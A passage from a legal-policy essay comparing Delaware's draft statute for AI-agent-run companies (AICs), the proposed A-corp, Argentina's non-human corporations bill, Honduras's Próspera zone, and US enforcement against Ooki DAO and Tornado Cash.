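Each test could last up to 24 months. The Secretary of State, as administrator of the trial, could stop a test at any time and order the AIC to dissolve if the Secretary had reasonable grounds to believe that the participant had broken the rules or departed from the approved plan, or was about to. Harm to the interests of Delaware or its residents would also be grounds. The participant could appeal only to the committee that the Secretary chairs. A creditor, the Secretary or the Attorney General could also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that was short of capital or acting unlawfully.

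Applicants would have to swear that they have the technical means to shut the agent down, because dissolving a company doesn't stop its software. The legislature would also reserve the right to amend or repeal the whole act, and any change would apply to every existing AIC. These provisions would give Delaware much more control over AICs than it has over ordinary LLCs.

The public would see little of this supervision. Applications, reports, complaints and investigation results would be exempt from the state's public-records law, which Quinn says raises questions about accountability. A participant could not tell the public about a complaint against it unless a law required it to. The committee could publish interim results and would have to publish a final report within six months after the last test ends. Until then, a supplier would have no reliable way to learn that other suppliers had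 complained about the same AIC. Participants could discard their records two years after leaving the trial, even though some claims against a dissolved AIC could be brought up to three years after it publishes notice of its dissolution.

A short clause in the draft would let the committee make agreements with other American or foreign regulators, so that participants in Delaware's trial could operate in their territory and entities authorized there could join the trial. If Argentina passed its rival bill for non-human corporations, for example, its regulator and Delaware's could each admit the other's companies. The clause sets no minimum standard for a partner's rules. The committee could require capital and logs as a condition of recognition, much as the Paris group of port authorities raised standards among ship registries. Or it could admit companies from a place with looser rules to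 gain access abroad for Delaware's own companies.

### The argument that AI-run business will go offshore

The public case for the bill comes mainly from two people who would help carry it out. John Nay, who wrote the 2023 *Science* essay with Daniel Gervais, is the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, which sells AI for legal and compliance work. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. In July, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argued in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that attempts to prohibit companies run by AI agents are unlikely to succeed. They think a state should give such agents a legal form, so that their conduct can be traced and injured people have a defendant with capital. They note that lawmakers and lawyers once disputed other business forms that many companies later adopted, such as the public benefit corporation.

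They argue that without prompt action, the activity will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. They cite no company that has moved for this reason and give no estimate of how many might.

Their claim is harder to believe because they begin with Nay's earlier argument that nothing in the law of several states clearly stops an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. If that is right, a founder who wants an AI-run company can already form one at home as an ordinary LLC, without a committee, a capital test or a log. Founders who want to keep a human owner have an even easier time. Andon Labs, for example, needed no special type of company to put Luna in charge of a shop.

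Callahan's example to the commission also suggests that this business will stay in the country. He said that Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to stock-trading platforms. A large American bank is among the companies least likely to move to an anonymous blockchain just because Delaware has no AIC statute. A bank is also bound by the contracts an agent makes on its behalf, although Callahan argued that nobody is clearly accountable when such agents make mistakes.

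There is some evidence that groups using software register abroad, especially DAOs in the Marshall Islands. An AIC would not help DAOs that went there to escape American federal law, because Delaware cannot waive that law. Fraudulent companies have even less reason to apply, since they would have to disclose convictions and set aside capital that their victims could claim.

The argument is stronger on what outsiders gain. A supplier that deals with an AIC knows that software manages it, knows whom to sue, and can expect some money to be available. An ordinary LLC run by the same software need not tell the supplier any of this. But founders choose the form, and the AIC's protections for outsiders mostly burden founders. The trial will probably attract careful companies that want a particular state rule waived or a clear statutory answer about AI managers, and legislators may learn little from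 its results about the companies that stay away.

### Fee income and Norm Ai

Delaware has a financial reason to offer new types of legal entity. Taxes and fees on companies registered there bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Spotlight Delaware reported that Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission in June that a new entity form would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues" and that the aim was to write the AIC into permanent law if the trial worked. The state also wants to protect its position as the leading home for American companies after Elon Musk and others publicly attacked it.

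The direct income would be small for a long time. Each AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000, so Delaware would need 20,000 of them to add 1% to the $2 billion, and the trial's application fee may only cover the cost of running the trial. Delaware's reputation as the first place to go for new business law is probably worth more to the state than this income. LoPucki's account of charter competition fits Delaware better than Wyoming, where the sums were trivial. But LoPucki also predicts that states will compete by removing burdens, and the AIC draft adds burdens that Delaware's LLC doesn't have. Another state copying the AIC without the capital rules would be a better test of that prediction.

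Norm Ai's role is harder to assess. According to the op-ed (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), the company leads a public-private partnership to develop the framework for working with industry on AICs. The original headline, *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, described the company as a partner in the proposal itself. Fortune replaced that headline the next day with one that didn't mention the company, but Norm Ai's website still presents the op-ed as the announcement of its partnership with the state.

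The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, reported that investors valued Norm Ai at $1.2 billion in June. It also said the statute was drafted alongside the company. Zeberkiewicz, whom Spotlight Delaware named as principal drafter, works for the Wilmington law firm Richards, Layton & Finger. According to the newsletter, an agent's contract would bind an AIC only if the AIC's compliance system could prove the agent had authority. The June draft contains no such rule. If a later version did, every AIC would have to buy or build a compliance system, and Norm Ai would be well placed to sell one. Even the existing duties to keep records and report to the state could create some demand for its products.

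Outside expertise is normal in Delaware, where practising lawyers write most changes to company law, but the Secretary of State would have an unusual number of roles under this proposal. The Secretary, who is promoting the AIC with a private partner, would also screen applicants, chair the committee that admits them, set their minimum capital and decide when to shut down an AIC. An independent administrator would make it easier to believe that the state would close an AIC whose failure embarrassed the programme.

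### The A-corp

Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have proposed a similar company for a different reason. They start from the problem that AI agents are hard to tell apart. A court needs to know which human is behind an agent, which they call thin identity. Thick identity means distinguishing the agents from one another, by sorting millions of them into lasting units with stable goals. The law needs it when a human owner can't fully control an agent, because punishing the owner then has less effect on what the agent does.

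The "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, is a proposed legal entity that humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court. Ownership would connect its actions to a human, which supplies thin identity. For thick identity, the proposal relies on self-organization. If an A-corp's money is useful for the goals of the AIs that run it, those AIs have a reason to keep out any agent that would waste the money or expose it to lawsuits. The law could then treat the A-corp as a single actor, however many copies of a model worked inside it, because a fine would reduce what all of them had to spend.

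An AIC would do the first of these jobs moderately well. Each one has a single member, a registration number and a human contact, although tracing the owner may end at an LLC. It would do the second much less well. The member can replace the agent at will, so the same AIC could be managed by a different model every month, and one model could manage fifty AICs whose suppliers did not know about the connection. If the state shut one down, nothing in the draft would automatically alert the customers of the others.

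For now that may be the right priority. The self-organization Arbel, Salib and Goldstein expect depends on AIs having stable goals and caring about what a company owns, and it is uncertain how far this is true of current agents. The AIC depends instead on the owner's incentives, which courts understand much better. It fails where those incentives are weak. For example, an owner with no money left in the company or its parent LLC has little reason to supervise the agent closely.

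### Criticism and the threat from Congress

Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the liability shield seemed too generous and that its supporters had not justified it adequately, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). If creditors can make the member cover a shortfall, the shield is weaker than an LLC's, and Baker's criticism applies mainly to members with no assets. If they can't, his criticism is much stronger, because the member would profit from decisions that no human made while risking only the capital. The General Assembly could settle the question by adding a sentence to the contribution clause.

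Other lawyers were more amused than worried. *Alternative Entities* (2026), a post on a blog for corporate lawyers, suggested that people might look back on the proposal as the moment when the AI craze "jumped the shark".

The most serious opposition so far has come from James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee. On 26 October he wrote to Meyer asking for documents on the AIC, including any safety assessments and details of industry's involvement. He warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

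Congress could close a haven in Delaware by passing a law that overrides the state's, without the threats to aid or bank accounts it would need to use against the Marshall Islands. But a law aimed only at AICs would remove the version with capital rules and disclosures and leave the ordinary LLC unchanged. To stop AI-run companies, Congress would have to regulate who may manage any American company, and probably define how much human involvement is enough. That would affect many businesses that already let software make routine decisions.

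Some members of Congress would rather hold the developers liable. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called for legislation to make technology firms liable for attacks by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that this put Hawley at odds with much of his party and the White House. Such a law could help the victims of an underfunded AIC more than any change to its charter, because the developer could usually pay damages.

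As of 19 November the bill was a draft with no named sponsor, and no legislator had introduced it. Legislators expect to take it up in 2027, when a new General Assembly meets. Because the bill imposes a tax and fees, Delaware's constitution requires a three-fifths majority in each chamber, or 25 of the 41 representatives and 13 of the 21 senators. If it passes, the trial would start within six months, and the act would expire three years after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

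## Argentina's bill for non-human corporations, and Próspera in Honduras

No higher legislature can override an Argentine law, as the US Congress can a Delaware statute. In late May 2026 President Javier Milei sent the Argentine Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 companies law, and promoted it as a way to create "non-human corporations". Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, described these as companies that are run by AI agents or robots, can sign contracts and hold assets, and need no human shareholders. The government's May draft, the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), is more conventional and requires people at several points, although few of them would have to pay if the software caused harm.

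### Automated Companies and DAO companies

Under the draft, an Automated Company is an ordinary company that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no human staff for its normal operations. It must declare this in its founding document and include "Automatizada" in its name. Whether a company qualifies depends on who does the work, regardless of who makes the decisions. Andon Market would not qualify, because Luna manages people who work in the shop. A web-hosting firm whose three owners made every decision might qualify if its servers ran automatically.

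The draft also creates a company type for DAOs, following statutes such as Wyoming's. A protocol (a set of technical and governance rules) determines how the company makes decisions and shares profits. The protocol must be essential to the company's organization, so a firm that merely keeps its records on a blockchain does not qualify.

### Which humans the draft requires

The draft defines a company as one or more persons who contribute to a business and share its profits and losses. Current law also requires a company to have persons, whether people or entities that people represent, according to El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina*. But a shareholder can be another company, and the draft would let one single-member company own another, which Argentina now forbids. Human shareholders are therefore optional only in that a company can own the shares instead.

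The company also needs an administrator, which can be a person or another company. A company that takes the role must appoint one human to carry it out, and the two are liable together. Administrators may let AI make decisions, but they remain responsible for configuring the system and supervising its results. Even if two companies could own each other, as in Bayern's scheme, each would still need a human to administer it. However, liability depends on fault, so an administrator who set up and supervised the software competently would not be liable for its mistakes.

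The DAO company needs a human legal representative to sign for it whenever an act requires a person. The representative is liable only for deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of powers, or breaking the law or the company's rules or instructions. A representative who lawfully carries out the protocol's decisions is not liable if they turn out badly.

A DAO company must also have a promoter, who signs the founding document and has unlimited liability for the costs of forming the company. That liability ends when the company is registered and takes over those debts. For example, a promoter who owes a notary and a programmer $4,000 for setting up the company owes them nothing after registration. If the protocol later loses $1 million of customers' money, the promoter pays none of it. According to Stanciuc's article, the bill still needs "a human on the hook for its debts", but that is true only of the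 early debts. The draft also calls the promoter a "person" without requiring a human, so a company could probably take the role.

Most outsiders injured by the company would depend mainly on its assets for compensation. The article on Automated Companies sets no minimum capital and requires no insurance, whereas Delaware's draft has a capital test. A court could make the owners or controllers pay if someone had used the company to break the law or frustrate creditors' rights, even without proof of fraudulent intent, but the bill directs courts to apply this remedy narrowly.

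### Anti-money-laundering duties

The DAO rules are much stricter about identity. Only people or entities that have passed identity checks may acquire tokens that represent a share in the company, and the company's system must link every share to its holder at all times. A company whose protocol is not yet running has six months after registration to comply, or the registry can cancel its registration. If the company has to register with Argentina's financial intelligence unit, one of its legal representatives must serve as compliance officer.

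Wyoming requires no such list from a DAO LLC, and the Marshall Islands normally requires the names of owners with at least 25%. The three programmers in Toronto could easily meet the Argentine standard, but the DAO of 2016 could not have, because it sold tokens to anyone who sent ether.

A DAO company dissolves automatically if it changes its protocol to remove the identity checks, but only from the date it registers the change, so a group that wanted anonymous members would have a reason not to register it. The registry could still cancel the company's registration, but officials would first have to notice the change, and they would need a court order to inspect any code protected as a trade secret.

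### The dispute over the bill

Milei's government hopes that light regulation and low taxes will attract AI firms to Argentina. A supportive opinion piece, *La sociedad automatizada es lo que Argentina necesita* (Diario Panorama, 2026), also presented the bill as a way to attract digital investment. Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, defended the bill before a Senate committee in June. He said there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe, according to Ybarra's *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (2026). The bill had raised doubts about liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*).

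La Nación's *Las incógnitas y oportunidades alrededor de las sociedades administradas por IA* (2026) noted that the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari also commented on the plan. Harari had already raised concerns about such companies in *Homo Deus* (2016), where he observed that the law treats Toyota and Argentina as persons that can own land and sue, although neither has a body or a mind. He thought algorithms might soon receive the same status, and that one could then own a business without obeying any human. The May draft does not go that far, because a company's members can normally remove its administrators, who are responsible for the software. The DAO company comes closer, since its human representative may only be carrying out the protocol's instructions.

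In September the Spanish news agency EFE reported harsher criticism from specialists it had consulted, who called the bill an unprecedented leap into the void that would turn Argentina into a "laboratory of artificial impunity" (ABC Color, *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*, 2026). The May draft gives legal personality to the company, not to the AI as EFE's summary said, and administrators remain liable for their own negligence. "Impunity" is therefore too strong a word for the Automated Company, although a victim could still find that the company had no money and that nobody had been negligent.

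Daniel Bensusán, the Senate committee's vice-chair, made a similar objection in August. La Arena's *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA* (2026) reported his warning that nobody would be held responsible for harm, and his demand that the provinces keep their powers over company registries. Perfil's *Fuerte cruce entre Patricia Bullrich y Ricardo Nissen* (2026) described a clash between Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, and Nissen, a company-law scholar, in which the Automated Company was among the most criticized parts of the bill.

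Bullrich then backed down and announced new wording that would require someone to be responsible for an automated company. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) presented this as the end of companies without human participation, but El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported that the responsible party could be a person or a company. Bullrich spoke first of physical persons, and then of a management body that included at least one company competent to control the software. The May draft already required a human behind any corporate administrator, so the change will add little unless the new text makes that human liable for more than negligence. It could weaken the draft if it allowed a company to be the responsible party with no human behind it.

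The bill was still before the Senate's General Legislation Committee in late August, and EFE still described it as a proposal a month later. A separate lower-house bill, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies and DAOs, and its title refers to human responsibility. On 30 November Milei called Congress into extraordinary sessions with a list of 11 bills, according to El Ágora Digital's *Milei convocó a extraordinarias con el apuro de suspender las PASO* (2026). Congress can consider only the listed matters in such sessions, so any other bill must wait until ordinary sessions begin in March.

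### How long Argentina could keep its promise

The May draft would take effect 180 days after publication. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the first Automated Companies could register around September, a month before the next presidential election. A new government with a majority in Congress could then repeal the law.

A hostile registry can do much of this damage without a repeal. In 2017 Argentina created a simplified company that founders could register within 24 hours. After the government changed in December 2019, the Buenos Aires registry, under Nissen, issued resolutions that made these companies harder to form and run. Milei's officials later removed many of the restrictions. The draft tries to prevent this from happening again by forbidding registries from issuing resolutions that restrict what the law allows, but a future Congress could still change the law.

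Argentina offers large investors a stronger promise. Under an incentive scheme Congress passed in 2024, qualifying projects get 30 years of stable tax and customs rules and can take disputes to international arbitration. The minimum investment is generally $200 million, which might suit the owner of a data centre but excludes almost every small group.

The effect of a repeal on a small group would depend on the legal form it had chosen. An Automated Company is an ordinary company with an extra label, so it could probably continue if a later Congress abolished the label. A DAO company would be at greater risk because it is a separate type. It might be treated like the older company types that the draft would abolish, which get a year to convert. After that, they fall under the rules for a "simple company", and their members lose the usual limit on their liability.

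### The Honduran zone law and Próspera's menu of rules

Honduras has already withdrawn a promise of legal autonomy. In 2011 its Congress amended the constitution to allow "charter cities", semi-autonomous districts with their own rules. The American economist Paul Romer promoted the idea. The Supreme Court struck down the scheme in October 2012 for violating national sovereignty and the constitutional form of government. Two months later Congress dismissed the four constitutional judges who had opposed it. In 2013 Congress amended the constitution again and passed a law for very similar districts, called zones for employment and economic development, or ZEDEs.

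Congress had dismissed the judges who rejected the first version of the zones, which Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a hostile account of the zones, calls a technical coup. Supporters can reply that Congress later amended the constitution by the prescribed procedure. Even so, investors had clear warning that the zones' legal basis was weak, since a later court might agree with the dismissed judges.

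Honduras Próspera, an American-owned developer backed by funds linked to the investor Peter Thiel, opened the first zone on the island of Roatán in 2020. Businesses there in regulated fields such as medicine and finance can adopt the regulations of one of about three dozen countries, propose their own for the zone's approval, or operate under a general common-law code. They must normally carry liability insurance. Private arbitrators settle most commercial disputes, and business tax is about 1% of revenue. Honduran criminal law still applies.

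Outsiders can become "e-residents" of Próspera and form a company there without visiting. Próspera therefore sells company charters as well as land, and the programmers in Toronto could have bought a charter.

### Repeal in 2022 and the ruling of 2024

Xiomara Castro won the presidency in 2021 after promising to abolish the zones, and in April 2022 Congress unanimously repealed the zone law. Congress also voted to remove the zones from the constitution, but it never held the second vote required in the next annual session. Próspera stayed open, arguing that existing zones were guaranteed a transition of at least ten years and that its investors had been promised 50 years of legal stability.

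In September 2024 Honduras's Supreme Court ruled that the zone law and the constitutional amendments behind it were unconstitutional. The ruling was retroactive, so in the court's view the zones had never had a valid legal basis.

This is potentially worse than an ordinary repeal for a small company with a Próspera charter. If Honduras denies that the zone ever had the power to register companies, a creditor in Toronto could argue that the three programmers were always a general partnership. A court might protect founders who relied on the registration in good faith, but they would have to litigate a point that a charter is supposed to settle.

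In June 2026, El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) reported that the zone was consolidating its hold on territory in Roatán despite the court's rulings. The state had withdrawn legal recognition of the zone but had not evicted anyone.

### The $10.7 billion claim

In December 2022 the developer and two related companies brought an arbitration claim against Honduras for about $10.7 billion, roughly a third of the country's annual economic output at the time. They sued under the free trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic, which lets American investors claim compensation if a member government expropriates their investment or treats it unfairly. The case went to ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre. Most of the claim is for expected future profits, and the total is many times what the investors had spent. Tribunals often award much less than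 investors ask for.

A treaty makes repealing the zone law more expensive without forbidding it. The tribunal cannot order Honduras to restore the law. If the investors win, they receive money and can enforce the award against Honduran state property in other countries.

As a made-up example, suppose Honduras's finance ministry thinks the investors have a one-in-four chance of winning and expects an award of $400 million if they do. The expected cost of repeal is then $100 million, plus legal fees. A government that values abolishing the zones more than that will go ahead, but a less committed one may settle. A very large claim can also deter a cautious government even if it will probably win, because a full award would be ruinous.

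Castro's government withdrew from ICSID in August 2024, but withdrawal does not end cases that investors have already filed. In February 2025 the tribunal in Próspera's case rejected Honduras's argument that the investors should first have gone through Honduran courts. *Honduras evita pagar $460 millones tras fallo favorable en disputa internacional* (Sarmiento, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an ICSID tribunal decided it had no jurisdiction over an unrelated $460 million claim by a Mexican company, JLL Capital. Próspera's claim rests on different facts, so its outcome cannot be predicted from that ruling.

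### Próspera under the new government

Nasry Asfura, whose National Party created the zones, became president in January 2026. Honduras rejoined ICSID on 16 August to attract foreign investment, according to El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026). Rejoining did not revive the zones, which Cruz (2026), in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*, described in September as still "legally void". By late October, Tercera Información was reporting that there was a new campaign to bring them back and that popular movements were organizing against it.

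Asfura could settle the claim more easily than he could restore the old law. The 2024 ruling rejected the constitutional amendments as well as the statute, and the current judges' terms run until 2030. A new zone law would either have to satisfy this court or lead to another confrontation with it. Investors would also know that the government after his might repeal the new law too.

### Repeal at home and pressure from abroad

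Foreign governments often have a specific complaint about a haven, which it can fix while keeping the rest of its business, as the Marshall Islands did to get off the European tax blacklist. But Honduran opponents objected to the zones' existence, so better disclosure or higher taxes would not have satisfied voters who saw the zones as a surrender of national territory, or a court that held them unconstitutional.

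Foreign pressure on Honduras mostly favoured the investors. In 2022 two American senators, one from each party, urged the State Department to take up the company's case. Democrats in Congress later asked the Biden administration to support Honduras instead. A major power may therefore protect a haven when its own citizens have invested there, as American shipowners helped protect Liberia's registry.

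Investment treaties protect investors against the host government but offer little protection against anyone else. If an American bank closed a Próspera company's account, the company could not use the treaty to make Honduras pay for that decision. The treaties also mostly help large investors, because bringing a claim usually costs millions of dollars. Three programmers who had spent a few hundred dollars on a charter would have too small a loss to justify a claim.

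On the other hand, the programmers could leave cheaply by forming a new LLC in Wyoming and transferring their code and contracts to it, with their customers' consent where necessary. Honduras has no power over Wyoming's registry, but a rule that the largest banking countries enforced together could apply to the company wherever it registered.

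## Ooki DAO and Tornado Cash: enforcement against groups without a charter

Honduras could cast doubt on Próspera's companies because their charters depended on a Honduran law. A group that never registers anywhere has no charter for a government to withdraw, and in the early 2020s some software developers hoped this would protect them from regulators. American agencies and private plaintiffs still took action against Ooki DAO, which ran a trading platform, and Tornado Cash, software on the Ethereum blockchain that makes cryptocurrency payments harder to trace.

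### From an LLC to its token holders

From June 2019, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner ran what became Ooki DAO's trading platform, a set of smart contracts, through a Delaware LLC called bZeroX. Customers used it to make leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices. A business can generally offer such bets to the American public only on an exchange registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures and similar contracts. bZeroX never registered, and its website advertised that customers did not have to verify their identity. The CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)* puts the company's fees at about $550,000 in just over two years.

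Bean and Kistner also held the platform's administrator keys, which let them change the code, pause trading and move customers' funds. On 23 August 2021 bZeroX handed these keys to a DAO made up of everyone who held the platform's tokens. Kistner had told users on a public call that the founders would be unable to do anything if regulators asked them to comply, "because we've given it all to the community". The DAO renamed itself Ooki DAO that December.

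The business hardly changed after the handover. Bean and Kistner proposed a budget for the DAO the next day, and the token holders approved it in September. The two founders kept promoting the platform and voting with their own tokens.

### Suing a group that had no address

On 22 September 2022 the CFTC settled with bZeroX LLC and its founders, Bean and Kistner, for $250,000. The CFTC (2022) said the founders were liable for the LLC's violations because they had controlled it, and for Ooki DAO's violations because they were active members. The same day the agency sued the DAO in a federal court in California, describing it as an unincorporated association consisting of the token holders who voted.

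Summer Mersinger, one of the CFTC's five commissioners, dissented. She would have approved a settlement based only on the founders' control of the LLC, according to her statement in Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Penalizes bZeroX and Founders, Targets Ooki DAO as “Unincorporated Association”*. The law firm Willkie lists a lack of statutory authority among her objections to the rest. Basing membership on votes also has the odd effect that a holder who votes to add identity checks and loses becomes liable for the lack of them, while a holder who doesn't vote does not.

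An LLC has a registered agent to receive lawsuits, but Ooki DAO had no agent, officer or office. The CFTC instead sent the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted them in its online forum, where a post soon appeared discussing what to do about the case. Judge William Orrick accepted this as valid service in an order of 3 October (Orrick, 2022).

Four outside groups, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, asked Orrick to reconsider. After a hearing, he told the CFTC to serve Bean and Kistner as well, in their role as token holders (Giancarlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2023, *CFTC Brings First of Its Kind Lawsuit Against a Decentralized Autonomous Organization*). He then rejected the groups' arguments in his *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022).

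One argument was that a DAO is a technology, so suing it was like trying to sue the internet. Orrick answered that the token holders had used the keys to run the platform just as the LLC had, and the CFTC could have sued the LLC. The groups also cited California cases in which a street gang was not an unincorporated association because its members did not share a lawful purpose, and said the same was true of Ooki DAO. By that reasoning, a DAO could avoid a lawsuit because its purpose was unlawful. Orrick replied that running an exchange is lawful for anyone who follows the rules, and that governing one together was a lawful common purpose.

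Orrick also went further than the CFTC, which had counted as members only the token holders who voted. He thought that holders who did not vote seemed to be members too, since the point of holding a token was to be able to vote, and anyone who did not want that power could sell.

### The default judgment and the unpaid penalty

Ooki DAO never appeared in court. Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* offers a more convincing explanation than Orrick's view that this was a strategic decision. Anyone who defended the case would have had to pay for it alone and would have identified themselves as a member from whom the CFTC could try to collect the whole penalty. About 1,200 blockchain addresses held the token at the time, according to Blockworks' *CFTC Legally Served Ooki DAO via Website Help Bot, Court Rules*. If each belonged to a different person, an equal share of the eventual penalty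 would have been about $536, and few people would risk owing the whole penalty to avoid paying that share.

A DAO can get around this problem by voting. Token holders of Mango DAO, another trading group, voted to offer the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a settlement in a 2024 case listed in Goodwin's *Digital Currency & Blockchain 2024 Year End Review* (2024). The money could come from the common treasury, and no holder had to come forward.

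On 8 June 2023 Orrick ruled for the CFTC by default. His *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) treats the DAO as a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act, because the act's definition includes associations. The DAO had traded outside a registered exchange, acted as an unregistered broker and failed to check customers' identities. Orrick imposed the statutory penalty of $214,514 for each of the three violations, or $643,542 in total.

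The lack of a charter did not affect the court's jurisdiction. Orrick asked only whether the DAO had enough contact with the United States as a whole. It did, because it offered the platform to Americans, some token holders voted from there, and Bean advertised it on Twitter while in the country. Under the same test, a DAO chartered in the Marshall Islands with the same American contacts would also have come under the court's jurisdiction.

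The court's *Judgment* (2023) permanently bans the DAO from commodity trading and orders it to take down the web pages that offered the illegal trades. Any American web host or domain registrar that receives notice must remove the pages it controls and tell the CFTC about other sites the DAO runs. Orrick thought closing the website might be the only way to give the ban any effect.

The decision is a weak precedent because no defendant contested the facts and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, although the CFTC's enforcement director called it "precedent-setting" (CFTC, 2023).

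The CFTC does not appear to have announced collecting any of the $643,542 penalty from the DAO or from individual holders. Kramer Levin cited an unverified website that valued the DAO's treasury at more than $3 million, but the people who held the keys to that money were probably outside the United States. The founders would have been the easiest to pursue, and the agency had already settled with them.

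The judgment also required the DAO to cease operations permanently, CoinDesk reported. Closing a website makes the smart contracts behind it harder for ordinary customers to reach, but it does not switch them off. Kramer Levin pointed out that a skilled user could still reach them with other software.

### Token holders as general partners

Customers had sued the same DAO four months before the CFTC did. In November 2021 a thief obtained a developer's keys through a phishing email and took about $55 million in customers' cryptocurrency. The DAO voted for a compensation plan that, according to the plaintiffs, would take thousands of years to repay customers in full. Nineteen customers who had lost a total of $1.7 million brought *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*. They claimed that the DAO had been negligent and that its token holders were general partners, each liable for the whole loss.

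California's default partnership rule covers two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners. The platform charged fees, so it was clearly a business for profit. The dispute was about co-ownership. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Denying in Part and Granting in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2023), Judge Larry Burns considered three kinds of evidence:

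- **Management.** Token holders could propose and vote on spending, hiring and policy. The defendants said these rights were narrow, but partners may control only part of a business.
- **Profits and losses.** Holders could vote to pay themselves from the treasury. They had never agreed to share losses, but California courts usually infer this from an agreement to share profits.
- **Contributions.** Some holders had received their tokens in return for putting money into the platform.

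Burns concluded that the plaintiffs had plausibly described a partnership that included every token holder. He let the claims go ahead against Kistner and two investors, Hashed International and AGE Crypto. He dismissed the founders' two LLCs, Leveragebox and bZeroX (which had dissolved before the theft), because the complaint did not show that either had held tokens or helped run the DAO. Burns also dismissed Bean, who had challenged the court's jurisdiction over him, although he thought it plausible that Bean was a partner.

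The founders argued that their LLCs protected them. Burns replied that the plaintiffs were suing them as partners in the DAO, which lacked that protection because its founders had chosen not to register it. Moving the platform out of an LLC had therefore exposed the founders to the kind of claim that LLCs are meant to prevent.

Each partner can be held liable for a partnership's full debt, however small their share. Suppose one of the three programmers in Toronto had held 1% of the tokens, and the customers won their $1.7 million. If the DAO did not pay, the customers could demand the full amount from the programmer, who would then have to recover $1,683,000 from the other holders, most of them anonymous.

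In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, another federal judge in California, Vince Chhabria, applied partnership law to much larger investors. Lido pools customers' ether and earns income by using it to help run the Ethereum network. Andrew Samuels, who had lost money on Lido's tokens, claimed that the DAO had sold them without registering them as securities. According to the complaint, founders and early investors had received 64% of the tokens. Chhabria ruled in November 2024 that Lido could plausibly be a general partnership and that three investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, could plausibly be general partners in it. He dismissed a fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because the complaint did not adequately allege that it had taken part in running Lido.

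Chhabria's approach is less alarming for small token holders because liability depends on what each investor did. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* warned that under *Sarcuni*, simply owning a token could make someone liable. Both decisions came at an early stage, when a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Neither case appears to have produced a trial verdict or appeal ruling that made an ordinary token holder pay.

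### Sanctions on code that nobody could change

The US government tried to block Tornado Cash's code itself. On 8 August 2022, the Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had laundered more than $7 billion through it. The listing barred Americans from dealing with the website or the blockchain addresses of the smart contracts.

Companies complied quickly, but the smart contracts kept running. GitHub removed the source code it hosted and suspended the developers' accounts. Circle, which issues a digital dollar, froze its coins at the listed addresses.

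Six Tornado Cash users challenged the sanctions, with funding from Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange. The Treasury was relying on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the president block property in which a foreign person or entity has an interest. A trial judge in Texas upheld the sanctions, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision on 26 November 2024 in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*.

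The appeals court reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that an owner can keep other people from using it. In 2020 Tornado Cash's developers had permanently given up the power to alter its main smart contracts, with more than 1,000 volunteers taking part in the procedure. After that nobody could change or remove the smart contracts or stop anyone from using them, so the court held that they were not property. The Treasury's regulations also counted contracts and services as property, but the judges thought the code was neither. It was not a contract because there was no second party with whom a user could make an agreement, and it was not a service because it was a tool rather than work that someone performed.

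This ruling interprets only one statute, which Congress could amend, and covers only code that nobody can change. Wyoming requires every smart contract of a DAO LLC to be upgradeable, so a group that registers under that law probably gives up the ruling's protection. Wyoming's nonprofit form, the DUNA, allows unchangeable contracts.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list on 21 March 2025. A month later the trial court declared the original listing unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

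### The prosecution of the developers

The successful court challenge over the code did little to help its developers. Dutch police arrested one of them, Alexey Pertsev, two days after the Treasury announced the sanctions. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. Pertsev argued that he had only built a tool and could not control how others used it. The court held him responsible for designing it without effective safeguards against criminal use. He appealed, and in February 2025 the court released him under electronic monitoring while he prepared his case.

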